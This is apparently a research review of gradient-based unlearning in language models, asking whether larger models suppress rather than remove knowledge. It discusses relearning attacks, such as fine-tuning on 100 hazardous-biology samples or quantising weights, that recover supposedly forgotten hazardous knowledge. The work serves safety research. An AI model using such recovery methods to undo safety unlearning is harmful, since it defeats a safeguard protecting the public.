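# How model size affects whether gradient-based unlearning suppresses or removes knowledge

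## Gradient-based unlearning and the difference between suppression and removal

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves like one that never saw some part of its training data. The reasons for doing this to large language models are partly legal and partly practical. Privacy laws in Europe and California give people a right to demand deletion of their data, publishers object to models that can recite their books, and a model that has learned detailed virology might help somebody build a weapon. The clean solution is to retrain from scratch without the unwanted text, but that costs about as much as the first training run. Researchers therefore usually use gradient-based unlearning, in which they briefly fine-tune the finished model with a loss function designed to undo what it learned from that text.

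Gradient-based unlearning can stop a model from giving the targeted answers, but they often return after a little more training, which suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. It is unclear whether this becomes more or less likely as models grow. Most of the relevant experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the weights set during training), and some use only 100 million, while the models that people most want to change are far larger. Results from small models overstate how well unlearning works on larger ones if knowledge becomes harder to remove with size, but they may understate it if larger models store different knowledge more separately. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026), one of the few studies to compare several sizes, calls the role of model size "under-explored".

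### The training objectives

Nearly all the methods share one skeleton. The researcher supplies a forget set $D_f$, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set $D_r$, data on which performance should stay the same. Training then minimises a weighted sum, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

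Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for its continuation, and $\lambda$ for the importance of the retain term. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$. Some researchers instead penalize drift from the original model's predictions. The methods differ mostly in the forget loss.

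Gradient ascent is the simplest choice:

$$\ell_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Language models learn by making their training text more likely, so minimising this quantity reverses that process on the forget set. But the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, and each step can move the model by a roughly constant amount even when the forget text is already very unlikely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Negative Preference Optimization* on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget them. Under gradient ascent alone, general performance quickly dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish. Such damage to material that should have survived is called the retain cost. Adding the retain term to gradient ascent limits this cost, and the combined method is called gradient difference.

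Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected half and puts the forget text there. With $\pi_0$ for the original model, $\sigma$ for the logistic function and $\beta$ for a positive constant, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)$$

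This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$W_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta + \pi_0(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

At the first step the two models are identical, so $W$ equals 1 and NPO is the same as gradient ascent. As the forget text becomes unlikely, the numerator shrinks while the denominator stays above $\pi_0^\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ is about 0.02 once the text has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, so the update is scaled down to almost nothing. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ would still be about 0.77 at that point, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. For a simple logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting point linearly in the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically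 under NPO.

SimNPO, the method of Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model. They had noticed that NPO spends its effort unevenly. On TOFU it did worse on the shorter half of the forget answers than on the longer half, with a "forget quality" of 0.58 against 0.81. (Forget quality is the p-value of a test for a difference between the unlearned model's behaviour on the forget set and that of a retrained model, so higher is better.) SimNPO divides by the length $|y|$ of the answer instead:

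$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + e^{\gamma}\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)$$

The margin $\gamma$ is normally zero, and the gradient weight then becomes

$$W'_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}$$

This weight also shrinks, but it does so when the average probability per token (roughly, per word fragment) is low, regardless of what the original model predicted.

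The fading gradient prevents the collapse, but it does not specifically promote removal. Both forget losses depend on the weights only through the probability of the forget text. When that probability is low, the gradient fades, whatever the weights still contain. Plain gradient ascent keeps updating the weights, but only to lower the same output probability, and the longer it runs, the more it damages the model's other capabilities.

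Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works further inside the network. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researcher draws a random direction once and keeps it fixed. The forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on forget text, at a chosen layer, and a vector of set length in that direction. The retain loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on retain text and those of the original, frozen model. Training therefore scrambles what the later layers receive when the input is hazardous text, while the retain loss limits changes on other text. The effect may still be shallow. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that standard RMU acts largely along the dominant directions of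 the activations, where changes are easy to reverse.

### What counts as removal

Researchers usually compare an unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the task as finding an output distribution as close as possible to that of a model retrained without the forget data. This is a more sensible target than a score of zero because, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out, the retrained model may get some forget questions right by generalising from the rest of its data. A model that never read a particular virology paper may still work out part of its content from textbooks, so unlearning only has to remove the extra knowledge that came from the forget set.

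Ren and colleagues' definition concerns outputs, however, and the worry about unlearning concerns what lies behind them. A stricter pair of definitions helps:

- **Suppression:** the model stops expressing the knowledge, but its weights still hold enough of it for quick recovery.
- **Removal:** the knowledge is no easier to recover than from a filtered reference model, meaning a model of the same size pretrained without the target data.

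The unlearned and filtered models being compared should be the same size, because larger models tend to learn anything from fewer examples. A large unlearned model could therefore regain a skill faster than a small filtered one even if it had kept no trace of the skill. Recovery speed is also a matter of degree, so real cases will often fall somewhere between suppression and removal.

Experimenters can use a relearning test to distinguish suppression from removal. They fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how much data it needs before the knowledge returns, ideally doing the same to the filtered model.

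Papers do not always classify unlearning methods by whether they suppress or remove knowledge in practice. Ren and colleagues classify them by intention, so they count gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal and RMU as deliberate suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, classifies methods by what they achieve and places most gradient-based ones at its lowest level, "behavioral suppression". *Position* (2026) proposes reserving the word "unlearning" for the strict sense and lists gradient ascent under "output likelihood suppression". The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the intended effect of a loss function is not evidence of how it changes the weights.

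### Why a low score cannot tell them apart

A model can fail a question because it no longer contains the information, or because it still contains it but can no longer use it to answer, and the score is the same in both cases.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found a way to distinguish suppression from removal. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, forget a group of TOFU's fictitious authors. Then they fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs from the same forget set, leaving out every pair that mentioned one chosen book per author. When asked for famous books by one of these authors, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law" before the fine-tuning and the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan", afterwards. That title appeared nowhere in the new training data, and since the author and the book are both fictitious, it almost certainly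 came from knowledge left in the weights. The fine-tuning recovered the missing keywords more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often the further the unlearning had gone.

A result from late 2026 shows how quickly a more capable model can recover unlearned knowledge. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) applied gradient ascent to the open model Qwen3-8B, which lowered its accuracy on WMDP's hazardous-biology questions from 64.8% to 38.9%. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 held-out samples from the same domain, training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Accuracy rose to 52.4% after 10 steps, 61.0% after 25, and 64.5% after 100, so 25 steps recovered about 85% of the lost accuracy. Gradient difference and a representation-based method resisted recovery only somewhat better, with accuracy reaching 58.2% and 55.6%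 after 25 steps.

Das and Roy also trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read the hazardous-biology knowledge from the model's intermediate layers. The probes reached more than 76% accuracy on the original model. After gradient ascent they still reached 67 to 68%, although the accuracy of the model's own answers had dropped to 38.9%. We would expect this gap if gradient ascent had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

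The rebound is not conclusive evidence of suppression. The questions have four options, so guessing yields 25%, and a model at 38.9% still showed some of the knowledge before fine-tuning. More importantly, the experiment had no filtered control. A Qwen3-8B that had never seen hazardous biology might also have improved quickly, by learning the subject from the 100 samples or by combining them with ordinary biology. It seems very unlikely that this would bring it within four points of the original in 25 steps, but without the control we can't tell how much of the rebound came from retained knowledge rather than new learning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the comparison needed, in which the same fine-tuning is applied to a retrained model and should ideally not bring the target back.

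### Matching the behaviour exactly

Imitating a model trained without the material more closely may not be enough to remove the knowledge. Gradient ascent is a crude method that leaves a model behaving oddly, rather than as if it had never learned the material. On TOFU, SimNPO reaches a forget quality of 0.99, which means the test can barely distinguish it from a retrained model, but Fan and colleagues saw that figure decline when they fine-tuned on a fifth of the forget set.

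In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models themselves, which let them build the filtered reference model that other studies lack. They call this model the oracle. In the language experiment, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion tokens of Korean, and trained an oracle with the same architecture on only the English. In the arithmetic experiment, they trained the first model on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and for the oracle they replaced the multiplication and division with ordinary English text.

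Next they trained the first model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both the retain and the forget data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two models' outputs, fell close to zero. They also trained a second student, starting from random weights, to copy the same oracle. This produced three models that behaved nearly the same: the oracle, a student that had once known Korean (or multiplication), and a student that had never learned it.

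Then they fine-tuned all three on the forget data for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and took the fastest recovery in each case. The student that had once had the capability regained it quickly, while the randomly initialised student and the oracle learned it much more slowly, at similar speeds. The pattern held in both versions and at every learning rate.

This comparison is well controlled because the two students had the same size, the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, but started from different weights. The difference in relearning speed must therefore come from something that the outputs did not show. This means a training objective based only on outputs can be fully met while the capability remains in the model. That is a problem for gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, and for any benchmark that scores resemblance to a retrained model. RMU works on activations instead, but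 models unlearned with it also relearned quickly in the same study.

Lee and colleagues made unlearning more robust through distillation, which trains one network on another's outputs. They unlearned a model with gradient difference, RMU, or a method that flattens the model's predictions on forget text, then trained a randomly initialised network to copy the result. The copies kept the desired behaviour and resisted relearning much better than the models they copied, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The copy gained less when the unlearned model was poor, as with RMU, which left the arithmetic model with only 62% accuracy on the skills it should have kept. UNDO, a variant that needs less compute, shrinks the unlearned model's weights, mixes in random noise and then repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest, it matched the robustness of filtered retraining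 with 60 to 80% of the compute, so removal is possible but takes compute closer to that of pretraining than to that of a quick fine-tune.

It is unclear how far the finding carries over to large models. Half of the language model's training text was Korean, whereas the material that people want to delete from a commercial model is usually a tiny fraction of its training data. The experiment shows that matched behaviour can hide a capability, but because every model had 100 million parameters, it does not show whether more or less of the capability stays hidden as models grow.

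### Three meanings of scale

Papers on unlearning use the word "scale" in several ways. It can mean the number of parameters, or parameters and training data together, since developers often train their larger models on more text. In the second case, a difference between a small and a large model may come from the larger model's extra capacity, or from the target facts appearing more often and in more contexts in its training data. These two explanations would require different remedies.

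The third meaning is the size of the forget set. Zhang and colleagues increased the share of TOFU that NPO had to forget from 1% to 90%, but they used the same 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in every run. With more weight on the retain term, NPO worked adequately even at 90%. This result is useful to anyone facing thousands of deletion requests, but it doesn't show how model size affects unlearning. Only the first two meanings bear on whether larger models suppress or remove knowledge.

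## The view that larger models are more likely to suppress

Some researchers have found that unlearning works less well on larger models. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, applied their own method to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. After unlearning, the larger models scored higher on questions about the people they were supposed to forget, and the paper concludes that larger models retain unwanted information "more stubbornly". *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports a similar pattern for LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. After NPO, the 7-billion-parameter version still gave exact answers to 21.79% of the single-step forget questions, and the 13-billion-parameter version to 36.07%. The paper attributes this gap to greater redundancy in the larger model.

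These results are weak evidence about suppression. A model's final score depends on its score before unlearning as well as on how much unlearning lowered it, and larger models usually start with higher scores. The Qwen experiment also used reinforcement learning with a reward for avoiding listed words, which may behave differently from NPO or gradient ascent. If a model still answers a third of the questions, unlearning has neither suppressed nor removed the knowledge.

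The better case for this view is an argument about how large networks store and change knowledge:

1. Larger models memorise more of their training data, and they store each fact more redundantly.
2. A larger model can satisfy the forget loss with a smaller relative change to its weights, which leaves more of the stored knowledge intact.
3. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so they also relearn from fewer.

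If all of this is true, unlearning in a large model would suppress the knowledge but leave most of it in place, and a little fine-tuning would bring it back. But most of the evidence comes from research on memorisation, compression and ordinary fine-tuning, not from unlearning.

### Memorisation grows with size

It is well established that larger models memorise more. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They prompted each model with the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of reproduced passages by 19 percentage points, in a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. (Zaradoukas and colleagues cite this work as showing "superlinear" growth,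 but a fixed gain per tenfold increase is logarithmic.)

Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models are just better at guessing how a passage continues. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did hardly any better than smaller ones. The GPT-Neo models all trained on the same data, so the larger ones probably completed more passages because of their size rather than extra text.

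*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) studied how models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters memorise and forget during training. Larger models needed fewer passes through a collection of Wikipedia articles to memorise 90% of it. The researchers then showed partly trained models a batch of new text once, resumed normal training, and tracked how much of the batch the models could still predict. That share fell quickly, then levelled off at a higher value in larger models.

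This suggests that large models retain traces of their training data, though Tirumala and colleagues point out that they studied natural forgetting, with no algorithm used to remove anything. They also counted a word as memorised whenever it was the model's top prediction. Larger models predict more words correctly even in text they were not trained on, so some of the difference is probably due to better prediction in general.

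However, better generalisation can't fully explain why larger models memorise faster. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) used training sequences with no statistical structure, which gave the models nothing to generalise from, and larger models still memorised them faster.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why size helps especially with rare material. They pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and mixed invented tasks into the training data at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. In a small model, updates from common text overwrote what it had learned from a rare example before the next one arrived. They measured this interference as the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that improved the rare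 task. The similarity averaged 0.10 in a 20-million-parameter model, where it varied widely, and was almost exactly zero in a 1-billion-parameter model.

This matters for unlearning because the information people want deleted, such as someone's address or an obscure laboratory protocol, is often rare. A large model therefore has knowledge to unlearn that a small one may never have retained. Low interference also means that training on retained data is less likely to erode the target knowledge by accident. But low interference should also make it easier to change the target knowledge without damaging the rest, so the finding doesn't clearly support either view.

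A model that memorises more before unlearning does not necessarily retain more knowledge afterwards. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that larger models reproduced more of the forget text before unlearning but showed a similar degree of forgetting after it. Evidence is also limited for benchmarks like TOFU, where models learn the target facts through fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied how verbatim memorisation scales in pretrained models and have done little work on fine-tuned ones.

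### Whether larger models store more copies

A model that memorises more facts may still store only one copy of each. Nobody appears to have counted the copies of a stored fact in language models of different sizes, so this part of the argument relies on indirect evidence.

Redundancy seems to be common. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At the position of the name, they replaced the activations in some layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still output "German", it didn't need those layers to process the name. By repeating this, they found a minimal set of layers for each fact. Most facts had at least one alternative set that also worked, usually longer and deeper in the network than the set the model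 normally used. Both models had 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether redundancy increases with size. Two sets of layers may also share some stored information, in which case they are not fully separate copies.

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) gives another reason to expect duplicates. Models used about as much capacity to memorise facts that follow from one another as to memorise unrelated facts. This suggests that models often store a fact and its consequences separately instead of deriving one from the other.

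The clearest measurements of redundancy by size come from other kinds of network. In small networks trained on toy problems, *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Law* (2024) found that larger layers had a larger share of neurons whose activity closely matched that of another neuron in the same layer. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a similar effect in image classifiers. With the rest of a wide final layer switched off, a random group of its neurons worked about as well as a full network whose final layer was the size of that group, provided the group was above a critical size. A wide enough layer therefore contains many interchangeable groups. These results fit the argument, but they concern general features for telling images apart or computing a function, and individual facts may behave differently.

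One way to test a language model for redundancy is to disable part of it and see whether the rest compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, another increased its contribution. If redundancy grows with size, larger models should compensate better.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* and found the opposite. They used six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. The models had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They disabled the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that retrieve the name. For each model, they estimated the effect of removing 0.5 logits of direct support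 for "Mary" over "John". Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the smallest model, the rest of the network added back about 0.55 logits, more than was lost. In the largest, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits lost reached the output. When they rounded the heads' weights to four bits instead of disabling them, the share of the damage that reached the output also rose, from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily at the sizes in between.

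Much of the small model's recovery came from heads that normally push against the predicted name, rather than from spare copies. These heads pushed less once the signal for that name weakened. Their opposition took away about 25% of the final margin in the smallest model but only 5% in the largest, so the small model could recover more when the opposition eased. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) likewise argues that some apparent self-repair on this task comes from opposition already active in the undamaged model.

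The experiment did show one sign of greater redundancy in the larger model. A single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive backup response in the 1-billion-parameter model, while it took 34 heads to reach that share in the 12-billion-parameter model. When Gupta and colleagues prevented these heads from adjusting, the damage in the largest model grew by about 0.30 logits. But the larger model's response restored less overall, even though it involved more components, so it is hard to assume that larger models are more redundant in the sense the argument depends on. However, the task only required the models to find a name in the prompt, and stored facts could follow a different pattern.

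### Whether the gradient reaches every copy

Even if larger models store more copies of a fact, removal is harder only if the gradient misses some of them. Suppose two copies contribute $a$ and $b$ to the score of an answer. If the score is $a+b$, gradient descent on the forget loss lowers both. If $b$ is a backup that matters only when $a$ fails, the score is closer to $\max(a,b)$. Training then lowers $a$ until $b$ is larger, then lowers $b$. A backup for the same prompt should not survive unless training stops early.

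A copy that the model uses only for prompts outside the forget set has no effect on the forget loss, so it receives no gradient and can survive any amount of training. There is some evidence that such copies exist. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that models store pretrained facts partly according to the format of the task, so a question and a fill-in-the-blank sentence may draw on different parameters. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning something in one language does not always carry over to other languages. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) found that after unlearning questions about invented people, models could often still complete those people's biographies, especially the larger models.

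Unlearning can also suppress copies of a fact that the gradient does reach. Suppose two copies each contribute 3 to the answer's score, and a third component, initially at 0, can subtract from it. If training changes all three at the same rate until the score falls from 6 to 1, each copy ends at 1.33 and the opposing component at 1.67. The answer has almost disappeared, but the copies still contribute 2.67 of their original 6. Later fine-tuning could restore much of the score by weakening the opposing component, without relearning the fact.

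We don't know whether unlearning is more likely to suppress knowledge in larger models. They have more components that training could use to lower an answer's probability, but in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, they relied less on components that already did so. The effect of size also depends on whether a model's copies of a fact become more specific to each format and language as models grow, or increasingly share one representation. If they share more, unlearning a fact in one format should also affect it in the others, which would make thorough unlearning easier in larger models.

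### Whether a larger model needs a smaller edit

The claim about smaller edits comes from a simple piece of geometry. Consider one linear layer with output $y = w\cdot x$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ the weights, and let $y$ be the score of a word that the model should stop producing. To lower $y$ by $D$, unlearning must change the weights by some $\Delta w$ that satisfies

$$D = |\Delta w\cdot x| \le \|\Delta w\|\,\|x\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\Delta w\| \ge \frac{D}{\|x\|}$$

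If each entry of $x$ has size 1, the length of $x$ is the square root of the layer's width. With $D = 5$, which divides the odds of the word by about 150 if the other scores stay the same, the smallest possible change is $5/32 = 0.156$ at width 1,024 and $5/64 = 0.078$ at width 4,096. If the weights have a total length of about 1 at both widths, as they do under common ways of initialising a network, these changes are roughly 16% and 8% of that length. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured in a real model.

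The calculation is correct, but it doesn't follow that the wider layer forgets less thoroughly. The smallest edit points along $x$. For a paraphrase with an input $x'$ of the same length, the score changes by

$$\Delta y' = -D\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{\|x\|^2} = -D\cos(x,x')$$

When the representations of the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the paraphrase's score falls by 1.5 instead of 5 at either width. Whether unlearning carries over to the paraphrase depends on how similarly the network represents the two prompts. The edit is smaller in the wider layer only because the input vector is longer.

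Real optimisers also don't necessarily take the smallest step. Adam, the usual choice for language models, tends to move each weight by about the learning rate at each step, largely regardless of gradient size. Suppose it takes 100 steps in a constant direction with a learning rate of 0.00001. Each weight then moves by about 0.001, and the total change is 0.032 at width 1,024 and 0.064 at width 4,096. On this fixed schedule the wider layer moves further, which reverses the ordering in the first calculation. The actual edit depends on the learning rate, the stopping point and the loss.

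Some evidence suggests that unlearning edits are small in practice. According to the survey of unlearning mentioned above, quantising an unlearned model, which means rounding its weights to save memory, can bring the forgotten knowledge back. A natural explanation is that rounding cancels changes smaller than the gap between neighbouring permitted values. If larger models receive smaller edits, then rounding should restore more of their knowledge, all else equal. Testing this would take little compute, but Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that rounding can also do more damage to a larger model, so the test would need a control model that never went through unlearning.

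### Whether faster learning means faster recovery

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make unlearning easier to undo. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Data Filtering* that as models become more sample-efficient, even a small amount of harmful text that slips through a pretraining filter could teach them something dangerous. A small amount of relearning text could similarly restore knowledge after unlearning.

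A result about intrinsic dimension seems to support this. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of adjustable values with which fine-tuning can reach a satisfactory result. To estimate it, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted fine-tuning to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d)$$

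where $\theta_0$ is the full set of pretrained weights, $\theta_d$ a short list of $d$ trainable numbers, and $P$ a fixed random projection that spreads these numbers over all the weights. They looked for the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the performance of normal fine-tuning. On MRPC, a task in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, RoBERTa-Base needed 896 numbers and the larger RoBERTa-Large needed 207. The same general trend appeared across more than a dozen pretrained models.

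Using this as evidence about relearning has a few problems. The trend had exceptions. With a simpler version of the projection, BERT-Large needed more adjustable numbers (2,493) than BERT-Base (1,861). The models also differed in pretraining, and Aghajanyan and colleagues found that longer pretraining lowered intrinsic dimension even when model size stayed the same. Most importantly, they counted adjustable numbers, not training examples. Every model trained on the same 3,700 or so sentence pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger model would have needed fewer.

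The MRPC result may even count against reading fast relearning as a sign of suppression, because the models had not learned MRPC and then unlearned it. They were good at picking up a new task. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, models that had already memorised one set of sequences also became more efficient at memorising new ones. A large model that has memorised a lot of other text could therefore relearn the target quickly even if no trace of it remained.

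The most direct evidence that larger models return to their earlier state comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). Ji, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then fine-tuned them in the opposite direction on 100 to 2,000 examples. Performance fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly later. They interpret the fast phase as a return towards the behaviour learned in pretraining, which they call "rebound", and the slow phase as resistance to moving away from it. They saw the same pattern in TinyLlama versions trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, so more training data can have the same effect as more parameters.

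Ji and colleagues explain rebound by the amount of data behind each behaviour. In their theory, further fine-tuning disrupts what a model learned from a small dataset much more than what it learned from a large one, and pretraining uses vastly more data than any later stage. Unlearning is also brief compared with pretraining, so if the forget text came from pretraining, we might expect the model to drift back towards it. In TOFU, the target facts come from a small fine-tuning set, so the theory predicts less rebound. Benchmarks like TOFU might therefore underestimate how easily knowledge from pretraining returns.

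But Ji and colleagues' size comparison tested tone and safety, not knowledge, and covered only three models. Their theory is about quantities of data and doesn't derive an effect of parameter count, which they leave for future work to quantify. The larger models may also have changed faster simply because they learn anything faster, including how to write negative reviews. Separating rebound from general learning ability would have required giving the same negative examples to models of each size that had never received the positive training.

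For unlearning, the corresponding control is a model pretrained on filtered data. Shilov and colleagues include this control, but at only one size. They trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. After RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model's performance, while models pretrained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million. General learning ability can't account for a six- to sevenfold gap between models of the same size, so RMU must have left a lot of usable knowledge behind. Larger models learn faster, so both figures should fall as size increases. Larger models are more prone to suppression only if the unlearned model's figure falls by a greater proportion than the filtered model's.

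## The view that larger models allow cleaner removal

Removal may be easier in larger models if they use their extra capacity to keep different subjects apart rather than to store the same fact several times. Unlearning virology would then do little harm to the model's knowledge of the rest of medicine, so developers could push the unlearning further before the model became useless for other things.

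The argument depends on entanglement, the degree to which the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept share structure inside the network. It requires that larger models be less entangled, that less entangled models suffer less damage from unlearning, and that less damage go together with more thorough removal. There is some evidence that entanglement falls with size, and one careful experiment on damage, but very little evidence links low damage to thorough removal.

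### How overlap turns into damage

The linear layer from the previous section shows why entanglement should matter. An edit that lowered a word's score by $D$ for an input $x$ changed the word's score for a paraphrase $x'$ by $-D\cos(x,x')$. The same formula applies when $x'$ comes from text the model should still handle well, in which case the change does damage.

Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative, so

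$$|\Delta y'| = D\,|\cos(x,x')| \approx \frac{D}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The typical cosine is about 0.031 at width 1,024 and 0.016 at width 4,096. With $D = 5$, one edit moves an unrelated score by about 0.16 in the narrower layer and 0.08 in the wider one. The changes from many edits in independent random directions partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of edits, reaching about 1.6 in the narrower layer and 0.8 in the wider one after 100 edits.

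*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) demonstrates the extreme case in an experiment on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill while a network trains on a new one. The researchers rotated an image classifier's internal features for a second task until they were orthogonal to those for the first. Training on the second task then changed the final layer's weights substantially, but predictions on the first task stayed the same.

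Some vectors inside real language models do spread out in this way. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the overlap between the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token, in four model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, as it would for random directions. They argue that the vectors must overlap because a model has to represent many more things than it has dimensions, but that extra dimensions let them overlap less.

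However, width grows slowly with model size. Liu and colleagues estimate that parameter count in one well-known family rises as width to the power 2.52. At that rate, a model with ten times the parameters is only about 2.5 times as wide, and the typical cosine between random directions falls by 37%. They also observe that developers scaling from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters seem to have mainly added layers. If so, this benefit would be smaller in the models that people most want to change.

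A bigger problem is that real activations are not random. A virology prompt and a general medicine prompt share grammar, vocabulary and much of their content. If their activations have a cosine of 0.3, the edit moves the medicine score by 1.5 at either width. That is about ten times the random level in the narrower layer and nearly twenty times in the wider one. Extra width lets training separate the two subjects but doesn't guarantee that it will.

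### Whether larger models are more disentangled

The view that larger models allow cleaner removal comes largely from research on image classifiers. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained models of several sizes on about 14 million images, then taught each model to recognise five kinds of object, followed by five others. While learning the second five, the smallest vision transformer, with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five, while the largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than half a percent.

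To find out why, they measured how much the models' representations of different categories overlapped. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are matrices of the features that a model computes for images from categories $A$ and $B$, and $\Sigma_{AB} = f_A f_B^T$ contains the inner products between them, the overlap is

$$S_{AB} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{AB}^T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{AA}\Sigma_{AA}^T)\;\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{BB}\Sigma_{BB}^T)}}$$

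The overlap is zero when the two sets of features are orthogonal. In pretrained models, the average overlap between categories fell as model size increased, which fits the view that larger models keep knowledge more separate.

But in models trained from scratch, overlap showed no clear trend with size, and larger models forgot about as much as smaller ones. In one 42.5-million-parameter network, pretraining lowered the average overlap from 0.907 to 0.466. More pretraining data and longer pretraining also reduced forgetting. Large language models get a lot of pretraining, so the view may still hold for them, but it is hard to attribute the benefit to the number of parameters.

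Another result from Ramasesh and colleagues is more worrying for unlearning, where most of the knowledge worth keeping comes from pretraining. They fine-tuned their models on photographs of house numbers and then retested them on the original pretraining categories. Size gave real protection in vision transformers, where accuracy fell from 48% to 30% in the largest model and from 27% to under 1% in the smallest. It gave almost none in ResNets, an older type of image network, where the largest model's accuracy fell from 45% to 0.3%.

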